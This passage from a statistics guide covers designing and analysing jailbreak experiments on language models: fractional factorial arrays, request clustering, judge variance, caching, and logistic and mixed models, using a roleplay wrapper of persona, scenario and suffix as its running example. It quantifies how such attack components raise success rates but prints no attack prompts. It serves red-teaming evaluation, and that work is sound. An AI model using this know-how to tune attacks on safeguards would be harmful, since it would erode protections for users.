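| 7 | 32 of 128 | IV | As with 16 runs, but 15 of the 21 two-factor interactions are separate from each other |
| 7 | 64 of 128 | VII | Main effects, two-factor and three-factor interactions, if larger ones are negligible |
| 11 | 12 of 2,048 | III, partial | Main effects, if two-factor interactions are few and small |
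| 11 | 32 of 2,048 | IV | Main effects, if three-factor interactions are negligible; two-factor interactions only in groups |
| 11 | 128 of 2,048 | V | Main effects and all 55 two-factor interactions, if larger interactions are negligible |

With five features, going from 8 to 16 runs lets the tester estimate all the two-factor interactions, which is well worth eight more prompts. With eleven features, the same improvement takes more than a hundred prompts. Unless a program can assemble the prompts, a tester with eleven features may do better to drop or merge some of them.

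Textbooks and statistical software list the best designs, so you don't need to construct one by hand. Vazquez and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also provide them. They asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, for the best two-level design in 36 sizes, ten times each. Gemini succeeded every time with eight runs, and in eight or nine of ten attempts with 16 runs and five to eight factors. GPT-5.1 failed in half its attempts at the design with six factors in eight runs. Both models did poorly on most 32-run designs, although Gemini produced the six-factor one every time. Some of the failed designs had strength 0, meaning at least one factor didn't have equal numbers of high and low runs.

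Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may be more reliable. A short program can check a table from any source by counting how often each combination appears in every pair and every triple of columns. The strength is at least 2 if all pairs are balanced, and at least 3 if all triples are. A seven-factor design has only 21 pairs and 35 triples.

### How AI researchers have used fractions

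Every published factorial experiment on jailbreaks so far seems to have run all the combinations rather than a fraction of them, so evidence on how fractions perform has to come from other areas. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) found that only about 5% of the jailbreak papers it reviewed even used statistical tests to examine changes in success rates.

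*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* trained a small language model with 16 of the 32 combinations of five switches: an attention gate (G), an optimiser called Muon (M), extra normalisation (S), a set of expert subnetworks (E) and a hybrid architecture (H). The design's defining relation was I = GMSEH, which makes it resolution V. The fifteen effects estimated with the first random seed had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the second.

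That agreement shows that the effects weren't chance, but it doesn't separate them from their aliases. The GM column gave +0.0108 with one seed and +0.0124 with the other, on a measure of prediction error where lower is better. That effect could be an interaction between the gate and Muon, an interaction among the other three switches, or a mixture of the two, and running a third seed would not distinguish between these.

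Adding the gate to the baseline lowered the error by 0.019, but its average effect over the 16 combinations was +0.0018, too small to distinguish from zero. The best run in the design had all five switches on. The design didn't include the run with only the other four on, so it's unknown whether that model would have been better without the gate.

Fractions often omit the combination the tester wants to recommend. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent in eight of the 16 possible combinations, using a resolution IV design with D = ABC. The main effects pointed to a three-component combination missing from the fraction, so the researchers ran it as an additional condition. If the combination that the estimates predict will be most successful is missing from a jailbreak tester's fraction, the tester should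 run it too.

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) tested five factors in 16 runs at resolution V. It used those runs only to estimate main effects, which was more cautious than the design required, and left interactions to a follow-up experiment with one factor fixed. The ENACT trial, which Walwyn and colleagues describe, was more ambitious. In it, 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff received written feedback with different combinations of six modifications, such as a patient's voice or specific actions. The trial used 32 of the 64 possible combinations. Each three-factor interaction was aliased with another, so the investigators chose in advance which half to include in the analysis. This design is a good model for testing six prompt features because ENACT's modifications are also features of a text.

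An array also loses its balance if the tester doesn't finish it. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used a computer program to select 242 configurations of a document-search system but ran only 167, and one factor lost one of its four levels. The researchers could still estimate the main effects and 28 two-factor interactions, some with less precision. In a jailbreak test, the missing runs are unlikely to be random. A provider that suspends an account after the most harmful prompts would remove the runs with the most features, so the tester should randomize the run order.

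The work closest to prompt features is *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026), which screened prompt components such as worked examples and instructions to check the answer, using mathematics problems and Llama 3.1 8B. Because long prompts can make models reason worse, *TCARD* fixes the number of components in each prompt. That rule excludes arrays of strength 2. With eight components and four per prompt, a given pair occurs together in 21% of prompts on average, and strength 2 requires 25%. *TCARD* instead searches for designs in which all components appear as close to equally often as possible, and so do all pairs. Removing run 8 from the eight-run array above gives a perfect example, in which every prompt has three features, every feature appears three times and every pair appears together once.

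### Are interactions between prompt features rare enough?

Small arrays rely on three regularities. Effect sparsity means only a few of the possible effects matter. Hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones. Heredity means an interaction is more likely to matter if its factors have main effects. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) justifies using a fraction of the full design by citing sparsity.

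*System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006), an MIT thesis, measured how often these regularities hold across 113 outcomes from 46 published full factorial experiments, mostly from engineering. It counted an effect as active if it stood out clearly from the other effects in the same experiment.

| Effect | Number examined | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 41% |
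| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 2.8% |

Heredity was strong. A two-factor interaction was active 33% of the time when both of its factors had active main effects, 4.5% when only one did and 0.5% when neither did.

Seven features have 21 two-factor and 35 three-factor interactions, so even at Li's low rates, about two of each would be active. In the eight-run design, each main effect has three two-factor aliases. If each alias has an independent 11% chance of being active, the chance that at least one is active is 1 − 0.89³, or 30%. If all the features have active main effects, the relevant rate is 33% and the chance rises to 70%. The 70% figure may be more accurate for jailbreaks, since testers usually pick features they have already seen in successful prompts.

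One experiment in the collection, on drag in disengaged clutches, had seven factors and nine active two-factor interactions. The grooving of the friction material had almost no main effect but was involved in five of those interactions, so a tester who screened the factors by their main effects would have discarded it.

Li's rates could be too high or too low. They may be too high because, as Li notes, engineers often run a full factorial only after eliminating unimportant factors. They may be too low because the thesis used Lenth's method, which estimates chance variation from the typical size of the effects and therefore misses real effects when there are many of them. In the small-model study, Lenth's method overestimated the variation between training runs about sixfold. For the seven roleplay effects, its threshold for an active effect would be about 53 points, so even the suffix's effect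 of 30.5 points would not count as active.

Comparing the sizes of effects is more informative. In Li's collection, the median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction, which was more than twice as large as the median three-factor one. In the roleplay experiment, the median main effect is 26.7 points and the median two-factor interaction is 4.3, which fits this pattern. All three two-factor interactions also reinforce the main effects, as most active ones in Li's collection did. But the three-factor interaction, at −9.4, doesn't fit, because it is larger in magnitude than any of the two-factor ones. One experiment on small models isn't enough to show that this is typical of jailbreaks.

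There is a plausible reason to expect it, though. Suppose a model complies whenever a prompt contains at least two of the three parts and refuses otherwise. Each main effect is then 50 points, every two-factor interaction is zero, and the three-factor interaction is −50 points. The roleplay results look roughly like this, since adding a second part to the first raised the average success rate most. If the model instead complied only when all three parts were present, all seven effects would be 25 points, and neither sparsity nor hierarchy would hold. The half of the experiment that includes the complete prompt would give an estimate of 50 points for each main effect, and the other half would record no successes.

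If safety training produces thresholds like these, resolution IV isn't enough, because it can alias main effects with three-factor interactions. In the 16-run design for seven features with E = ABC, a useless feature in column E would again appear to lower the success rate by 9.4 points if the roleplay parts were in A, B and C. The tester can avoid this by using the 16-run resolution V design for five features or the 32-run resolution VI design for six. For seven features, the 32-run design in the table has only one four-letter word, so only the four features in that word have main effects aliased with three-factor interactions. Those four should include no more than two of the features that seem likely to work together.

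## Counting how many trials are independent

Whichever array a tester chooses, the precision of the estimates depends on the number of trials and on how independent those trials are.

Suppose an experiment has eight runs of 100 trials each, and 40% of the trials succeed. A main effect compares 400 trials with the other 400. If all 800 are independent, its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 3.5 percentage points,

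and the 95% confidence interval extends about 6.8 points on either side of the estimate. But trials in a jailbreak test usually share requests, wordings, a judge and a server, and each of these can make the real uncertainty much larger.

### Repeated samples of one request

Now suppose that each run has its own 10 requests and the tester collects 10 responses to each. There are still 800 trials, but responses to an easy request tend to succeed together and responses to a hard one tend to fail together. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between requests:

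ICC = variance between requests / (variance between requests + variance within requests).

With an average success rate of 40% and an ICC of 0.3, a request that has succeeded once has a 58% chance of succeeding on the next attempt, and one that has failed once has a 28% chance.

The design effect is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the variance of an average. With *m* responses per request, it is

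1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from 3.5 to 6.7 points, so the 800 trials give about as much information as 216 independent ones. Collecting more responses to the same 80 requests would barely help, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 6.0 points.

An ICC of 0.3 is not unusual. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, works through a case where the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6, so the ICC is one third. Collecting two responses per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

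The ICC can differ widely between tests with the same average score. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores differed less between questions. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, repeating a scenario produced more variance than changing the scenario did, on all nine measures. A tester therefore has to estimate the ICC from a pilot with at least two responses per request.

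Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness within each request. If the chances of success on yes-or-no questions are spread evenly between zero and one, that setting turns every chance above one half into certain success and every chance below it into certain failure. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating a question adds no information. In practice, a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine points at that setting.

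### Using the same requests in every run

The 6.7-point standard error arises mainly because the runs used different requests. If the four runs with the persona happened to get easier requests, the persona would appear to help. When every run uses the same requests, an easy request raises the success rate both with and without the persona, so its effect cancels out.

Differences between requests in the persona's effect don't cancel. The persona might add 30 points on one request and nothing on another. With *R* requests, *N* trials in total, and every request tried equally often in every run, the variance of a main effect is

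τ²/*R* + 4σ²/*N*,

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect across requests and σ² is the average variance within a request. In the running example σ² = 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.168. The table compares three ways to spend 800 trials, with the ICC in each run held at 0.3.

| Plan | Standard error if the effect is the same on every request | Standard error if τ is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 different requests per run, 10 responses each | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |
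| The same 10 requests in every run, 10 responses each | 2.9 points | 5.6 points |
| The same 100 requests in every run, 1 response each | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |

The last plan is usually best. The second is adequate if the tester only wants to know about those 10 requests, because variation between requests is then not a source of error. In NIST's guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They call performance on the questions in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy", and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone studying jailbreaks normally wants results that generalize, because attackers aren't limited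 to the requests in the benchmark.

The standard error is easy to calculate when every request appears in every run. The tester works out the persona's effect for each request, then divides the standard deviation of those effects by the square root of the number of requests. In the last plan the standard deviation would be about 33 points, which gives a standard error of 33/√100 = 3.3 points. Miller recommends the same procedure, called a paired analysis, for comparing two models on the same questions. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates paired and clustered standard errors from a table of scores.

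### Near-duplicate requests

Two requests that ask for almost the same thing in different words are not independent. The tester can spot them because their successes and failures match across the runs much more often than those of unrelated requests. The tester can then keep only one request from each group, or keep them all and treat the group as a cluster.

A clustered standard error adds a term to the ordinary one for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

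SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *n* is the number of scores, *s̄* is their mean and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different scores from the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three tests whose questions come in groups:

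| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (maths questions, each in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |

MGSM has ten versions of each question, so a ratio of 1.88 implies an ICC of about 0.28. A jailbreak tester who translates each request into ten languages will probably see a similar ICC.

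The right grouping isn't always obvious. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, October 2026) tested whether a model can tell from a summary of an AI agent's memory that the memory contains outdated information. The researchers had added information about outdated records to the summary and made two changes to the prompt, all at once, so they ran a factorial experiment to separate the three effects. They measured the probability that the model scores a question affected by outdated information higher than one that isn't. The questions belonged to 40 simulated users, and the researchers calculated each interval twice, once by resampling individual questions and once by resampling whole users.

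| Change | Main effect | Interval by question | Interval by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about outdated records | +0.198 | 0.152 to 0.242 | 0.130 to 0.264 |
| First prompt change | +0.013 | −0.011 to 0.035 | −0.007 to 0.035 |
| Second prompt change | −0.019 | −0.045 to 0.003 | −0.040 to 0.001 |

Grouping by user made the first interval about 1.5 times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of 2.2. If the factorial used the main study's 661 questions, or about 17 per user, the clusters would be large enough for a weak correlation (an ICC of only 0.08) to cause this.

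The other two intervals became slightly narrower, which fits the formula for shared requests, where only variation in the effect counts. The value of the extra information probably depends on what each user's memory contains, while the prompt changes were the same for everyone. A grouping can therefore matter for only some of the factors in an experiment. Mullick and Tüzün call a difference reliable only if both intervals exclude zero, which is a good rule for a tester who isn't sure how to group the requests.

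Some data have several layers, such as requests within topics within benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing such data with the kind of model that the next section describes.

### One wording is one sample of "persona"

If a tester writes one persona text and uses it in thousands of trials, the experiment measures the effect of that text very precisely. But it has a sample size of only one for estimating the effect of personas in general.

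The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman raised this problem in the 1960s. Westfall, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with two titles for an imaginary brain-scanning paper. The first title says that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. An experiment with those six words supports only the first title, even if a thousand people take part, because the words may differ in ways unrelated to grammar. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which applies the argument to language-model tests, credits Clark (1973) with describing the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A fixed factor has only the levels that appear in the experiment, whereas a random factor's levels are a sample from a larger population,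 and its analysis has to allow for results varying from sample to sample.

The fallacy produces more false positives as the number of requests grows. Suppose that personas have no effect on average, but individual wordings raise or lower the success rate with a standard deviation of 10 points. A tester who uses one wording, with 100 requests in each of the eight runs, and ignores this variation will calculate a standard error of 3.3 points and find a "significant" persona effect 54% of the time. With 1,000 requests per run, the calculated standard error falls to 1.0 point and the false-positive rate rises to 84%.

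Simulations in psychology gave similar results. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases false-positive rates were at least ten times the intended rate. Westfall and colleagues simulated brain scans with moderate variation between stimuli. Allowing for that variation reduced the apparent strength of the effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

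To treat wordings as a random factor, the tester writes *W* wordings of the persona and adds a term to the variance:

τ²/*R* + ω²/*W* + 4σ²/*N*,

where ω is the standard deviation of the persona's effect between wordings. Messing gives a fuller formula for average scores, with terms for judges, temperatures and pairwise interactions. With ω at 10 points and the other values as before, the standard errors are:

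| Wordings of the persona | 100 requests, 800 trials | 1,000 requests, 8,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 points | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 5.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |

Five wordings with 800 trials are much better than one wording with 8,000. The extra wordings require no extra trials, because the tester can rotate them across requests and runs. With five wordings and four runs that contain the persona, each request gets a different wording in each of those runs, and each wording appears equally often in every run.

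Rotation also makes it possible to estimate ω. In the 800-trial experiment, each of the five wordings appears in 80 trials on 80 different requests. Suppose the success rates are 34%, 58%, 46%, 41% and 61%. Their standard deviation is 11.4 points, but chance alone would give rates based on 80 trials a standard deviation of about 5.6. Subtracting the variances leaves

√(11.4² − 5.6²) = 9.9 points

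for the wordings themselves. An estimate from five wordings is rough, so a 95% interval that depends mostly on it should extend about 2.8 standard errors on either side, not the usual 2.

A tester who collects only one response per wording can't make this subtraction and may mistake chance variation for an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes this mistake as another form of the same fallacy.

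It is unclear how much wording matters in jailbreak tests. Messing found that rewording the instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety test, and that accuracy on a large multiple-choice test ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. But those variants had to keep the same task and answer format. Two personas can differ in occupation, tone and backstory, which leaves much more room for variation. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that success rates vary substantially with an attack's templates and settings, and that researchers should report the spread across variants alongside the usual rate.

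In the roleplay experiment, adding the persona to the other two parts produced a gain of 12.4 points, with an interval of ±1.6 points. That interval applies only to the four wrappers tested. If the gain varied between wrappers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for wrappers in general would be about ±16 points and would include zero.

One wording is sometimes enough, for example when a developer only wants to know whether a particular jailbreak circulating online works on a new model. Treating wordings as random can also make a test miss real effects, since Forster and Dickinson found that tests which allow for variation between items are very conservative when the items hardly vary.

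### A shared judge

When one judge scores every response, its errors don't average out as the number of trials grows. Messing had three judge models score 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' average strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%. In this application and one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored such sources of variance were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

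These figures are for an average safety score. The problem is usually smaller for a feature's effect. If one judge is stricter than another by the same number of points in every run, that difference cancels, just as the difficulty of shared requests does. Only the judges' disagreement about the effect itself remains.

The tester can find this out by having two or three judges score the same responses, or a random sample from every run, and calculating each effect separately for each judge. If the persona adds 20 points according to one judge and 8 according to another, the tester should report that disagreement. Scoring a response three times with the same judge is much less informative. In Messing's experiment, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions reduced it by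 only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models two equivalent sets of instructions, phrased differently. On ten questions with 20 trials each, one model's majority verdict differed between phrasings on two questions, and the other's on three. Ten questions are too few for a reliable figure, but the result is a good reason to finalize the judge's instructions before the first trial and to try a second phrasing on a sample. In *LLM judges on trial*, the AI Security Institute presents a statistical framework that estimates a judge's reliability together with the answer to the main research question.

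### Earlier turns and cached responses

A model may be more likely to refuse a request if it has just refused another in the same conversation, and more likely to comply if it has just complied. A sign of this effect, called carry-over, is a success rate that depends on a trial's position in the conversation or on the outcome of the previous trial. The remedy is to start a new conversation for every trial and switch off any memory that persists between conversations. Carry-over can also affect a whole account if the provider tightens its filters after a series of harmful prompts. Comparing early and late trials on the same account helps detect this.

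If the tester wants to study whole conversations, each conversation counts as one trial or one cluster. The fraud and cybercrime study mentioned earlier had 216 prompts, but they formed only 18 series of twelve. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends an analysis that allows for variation between sessions as well as between prompts. These measures are not enough when an attacker adapts to the model's answers.

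Cached responses are easier to detect. Some services and testing programs store the response to a prompt and return it when they receive the same prompt again, so ten "samples" are ten copies of one sample. The ICC is 1, the design effect is 10, and the standard error in the opening example rises from 3.5 to 11.0 points. Long responses that match word for word at a temperature above zero are a strong sign of caching, especially if they arrive unusually fast. Short refusals can match by chance. The tester should switch the cache off and repeat the affected trials, or count each set of copies as one trial. A cache that only saves the model's processing of the prompt is harmless, because the model still generates a new response.

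### Models that change during the test

A provider can update a hosted model or its filters without notice. Suppose the tester completes all four runs without the persona on Monday and all four with it on Tuesday. If a new filter added overnight lowers every success rate by 10 points, the persona's estimated effect will be 10 points too low. The tester can't detect this error from the 800 trials, because the filter changed exactly when the persona did.

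The tester should request a specific model version where the provider offers one, and save the version name returned with each response. Sending a small set of fixed control prompts every few hours can reveal changes that don't show up in the version name. Most importantly, the tester should randomise the order of the trials by listing every combination of run, request and wording, shuffling the whole list with a recorded random seed and sending the prompts in that order. An update then affects all the runs about equally.

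Random order leaves some imbalance to chance, and blocking removes it. A block is a group of trials run under similar conditions, such as on the same day. For a two-day test, the simplest plan is to try 50 of the 100 requests in all eight runs on the first day and the other 50 on the second, in random order each day. A change overnight then affects every run equally and cancels out of every effect. The tester can also calculate the persona's effect for each day separately. If the two effects differ by more than chance would explain, the overnight change has altered how the model responds to personas, which an average over both days would hide.

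If the tester can't fit all eight runs into one day, the best split for the roleplay parts is into the two halves from the previous section, with P, S, U and PSU on the first day and the bare request, PS, PU and SU on the second. Each part is present in two of the four runs each day, so an overnight change doesn't affect the main effects or the two-factor interactions. It does affect the three-factor interaction, which compares one day with the other. A drop of 10 points on the second day would have turned the interaction of −9.4 into +0.6.

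Testers of military equipment face the same problem with weather and crews. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes treating each day's deviation from the average as a random effect, so that the results apply beyond the days of the test. As with wordings, a test that covers only two days has a sample of two for estimating how much results vary from day to day.

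### Split plots for factors that are hard to change

A tester can randomise every trial only if they can change any factor at any time. If the system prompt is part of a deployed product, changing it may require a new deployment, and a tester can't redeploy the product 800 times. Farmers had a similar problem with treatments such as irrigation, which they could only apply to large plots. They split each large plot into small ones and varied the fertiliser between them, which gave the split-plot design its name.

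In a jailbreak test, each deployment is a large plot and the prompts tried on it are the small ones. The system prompt varies only between deployments, while the persona and scenario vary within each. The two kinds of factor therefore have different standard errors. Suppose that two deployments of the same system prompt differ in their success rates, for reasons such as server load or filter settings, with a standard deviation of 6 points. With 800 trials on shared requests and effects that don't vary between requests, the standard errors are:

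| Deployments | System prompt effect | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one per system prompt) | 9.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 8 (four per system prompt) | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

The interaction between persona and system prompt also has the smaller standard error, because it compares persona effects measured within deployments. A common mistake is to analyse all 800 trials as if the tester had randomised each one separately, which would give the system prompt a standard error of 2.9 points too.

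With only one deployment per system prompt, the tester can't estimate how much deployments vary, and so can't calculate the 9.0 points. Redeploying each version several times, in random order, solves this. If the interface accepts a different system message with every call, the factor isn't hard to change and the tester doesn't need a split plot.

### How many requests, wordings and trials

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs a standard error of about the effect size divided by 2.8. For an effect of 10 points, the standard error must be 3.6 points, which takes about 754 independent trials if the success rate is 40%. Detecting an effect of 5 points takes four times as many.

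Miller's formula for paired comparisons allows for differences between questions. Adapted to a factor in an eight-run experiment, the number of requests is

*R* = 7.85 × (τ² + σ²/(2*m*)) / δ²,

where δ is the smallest effect worth detecting and *m* is the number of responses per request in each run. With τ at 15 points, σ² at 0.168 and one response per request in each run, detecting a 10-point effect takes 84 requests, or 672 trials. With four responses it takes only 35 requests but 1,120 trials. Repeating requests makes sense when good ones are scarce, and otherwise adding new ones is more efficient.

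The formula assumes that the tester only cares about the wordings in the experiment. If the result should hold for personas in general and ω is 10 points, the requirements for detecting a 10-point effect are much higher:

| Wordings | Requests | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 10 | 389 | 3,112 |
| 20 | 138 | 1,104 |
| 40 | 104 | 832 |

With five wordings, variation between wordings alone gives a standard error of 10/√5 = 4.5 points, so more requests can't bring the total down to 3.6. If ω were 5 points instead of 10, five wordings and 138 requests would be about enough. The table is slightly optimistic when there are few wordings because it treats ω as known.

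Psychologists have reached similar numbers for experiments that sample both people and stimuli. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition in reaction-time studies, for example from 40 participants and 40 stimuli. Jailbreak tests have different outcomes and variances, so the tester needs a pilot to plan the main experiment. A reasonable pilot would use 20 to 30 requests in every run, with five wordings of each feature and two responses to each prompt. Messing also recommends a small pilot, covering the prompts and judges that will vary.

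## Estimating effects from success-or-failure data

After the trials, the tester has a count of successes and failures for each run. The simplest way to estimate effects from these counts is to compare success rates. Logistic regression compares odds instead, and a mixed model also accounts for trials that share a request or wording.

### Contrasts of success rates

A contrast adds up the runs' success rates with plus and minus signs. The earlier formula for the persona's main effect, ¼ Σ *py*, is one example. If run *j* has success rate *p*ⱼ in *n*ⱼ independent trials, the standard error is

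¼ √(Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*n*ⱼ).

All seven effects have the same standard error, because the signs disappear when squared. If a tester had obtained the roleplay rates from only 100 trials per run, the standard error would be 3.1 percentage points and each 95% interval would extend 6.0 points on either side of the estimate. The interval for the persona's effect would run from 12.5 to 24.5 points, and the interval for the three-factor interaction from −15.4 to −3.4.

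When every run uses the same requests, the paired analysis from the previous section gives a better standard error. With one response per run, a request's persona contrast can take only nine values, from −100 to +100 points in steps of 25, but the average over 100 requests is approximately normally distributed. The paired analysis also works for interactions.

### Logistic regression

The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. Logistic regression models the natural logarithm of the odds. For the three roleplay parts, the full model is

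log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + ½(*b*₁P + *b*₂S + *b*₃U + *b*₄PS + *b*₅PU + *b*₆SU + *b*₇PSU).

P is +1 if the prompt contains the persona and −1 if it doesn't, S and U work the same way for the scenario and suffix, and PS is the product of P and S. The constant *b*₀ is the average log-odds over the eight runs, *b*₁ to *b*₃ are the main effects, and *b*₄ to *b*₇ are the interactions. The ½ makes the main effects and interactions match Yates's definitions. Software that codes levels as −1 and +1 without the ½ prints coefficients half as large, and software that codes them as 0 and 1 prints effects relative to the bare request.

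These are the effects from the rates in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, with intervals for the imaginary experiment of 100 trials per run:

| Effect | Percentage points (each ±6.0) | Log-odds (each ±0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 18.5 | 0.89 |
| S | 26.7 | 1.25 |
| U | 30.5 | 1.46 |
| PS | 4.3 | 0.21 |
| PU | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| SU | 7.6 | 0.27 |
| PSU | −9.4 | −0.37 |

Raising *e* to the power of a log-odds effect gives an odds ratio. The persona's effect of 0.89 therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4 on average. Odds ratios can look more alarming than the rates they correspond to. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), the model Pixtral 12B had a coefficient of 4.27 relative to GPT-4o, which is an odds ratio of about 72. If GPT-4o failed on 5% of a set of prompts, Pixtral would fail on about 79% of them.

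In an orthogonal design, dropping an interaction from an analysis in percentage points doesn't change the other estimates. In logistic regression it can change them, because runs with success rates near 50% get more weight. The tester should therefore decide which terms to include before seeing the results.

### Requests and wordings as random effects

A mixed model adds terms for the particular request and wording in each trial. For request *r* and persona wording *j*, the right-hand side becomes

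*b*₀ + ½(*b*₁P + … + *b*₇PSU) + *a*ᵣ + ½P*d*ᵣ + *w*ⱼ.

- *a*ᵣ is how much easier request *r* is than a typical request.
- *d*ᵣ is how much the persona's effect on request *r* differs from its average effect.
- *w*ⱼ is how much better wording *j* works than a typical persona wording. It applies only to trials that contain the persona.

The model treats each of these as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates the three standard deviations. The scenario and the suffix need their own versions of the last two terms.

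Requests can differ greatly in how often they succeed. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, the prompts' intercepts, which correspond to *a*ᵣ, had a variance of 3.67 (a standard deviation of 1.92), compared with a variance of 0.43 for the participants' intercepts. If a typical prompt succeeded 20% of the time, one a standard deviation easier would succeed 63% of the time, and one a standard deviation harder would succeed only 4% of the time. The corresponding standard deviations in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* were only 0.76 and 0.64 in its two main experiments.

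Both of these studies and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gave each prompt its own intercept but included no counterpart to *d*ᵣ. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which had 18 people rate responses to 363 prompts, gave each prompt and each rater an intercept. A prompt intercept allows some requests to be easier than others, but without *d*ᵣ, a feature has the same modeled effect on the log-odds for every request. If the true effect varies between requests, the interval for the feature's average effect is too narrow. A study of prompt features should include *d*ᵣ unless the software can't fit it.

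A mixed model's effects also differ from those calculated from pooled rates. The complete roleplay wrapper raised the log-odds of success by 6.0 on AdvBench and 1.9 on HarmBench. These gains average 4.0, but the rates pooled over both benchmarks give only 3.2. Pooling easy and hard requests usually shrinks log-odds effects, so the figures in the table probably understate the effects on a typical request.

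A mixed model relies on assumptions that can make its intervals narrower. When NIST compared three ways of estimating how well models would do on questions like those in a benchmark, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals. The estimates of *a*ᵣ also show which requests succeed far more often than the others, and such requests may not be violations at all.

### Interactions depend on the scale

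Suppose that a persona always multiplies the odds of success by 3 and a scenario always multiplies them by 9. In log-odds, the two features don't interact. In percentage points they do, and the sign depends on how often the bare request succeeds:

| | Neither | Persona only | Scenario only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More resistant model | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | +5.0 points |
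| Less resistant model | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% | −9.3 points |

A tester working in percentage points would report that the features strengthen each other on one model and overlap on the other. Conversely, rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% show no interaction in points but one of −0.25 in log-odds. If the persona raises the success rate with the scenario and lowers it without, the interaction remains on every sensible scale, because such scales keep the rates in the same order.

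The roleplay results are fairly similar on the percentage and log-odds scales. On both, the suffix has the largest of the three main effects and the persona the smallest, and the three-factor interaction is larger than any two-factor one. In log-odds, the first part adds 0.49 on average, the second 1.57 and the third 1.16. The third part still adds less than the second, so the percentage scale explains little of that difference, contrary to the earlier suspicion.

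The choice of scale has more effect on how certain the interactions look. With 100 trials per run, the interval for the scenario–suffix interaction excludes zero when measured in percentage points but not in log-odds.

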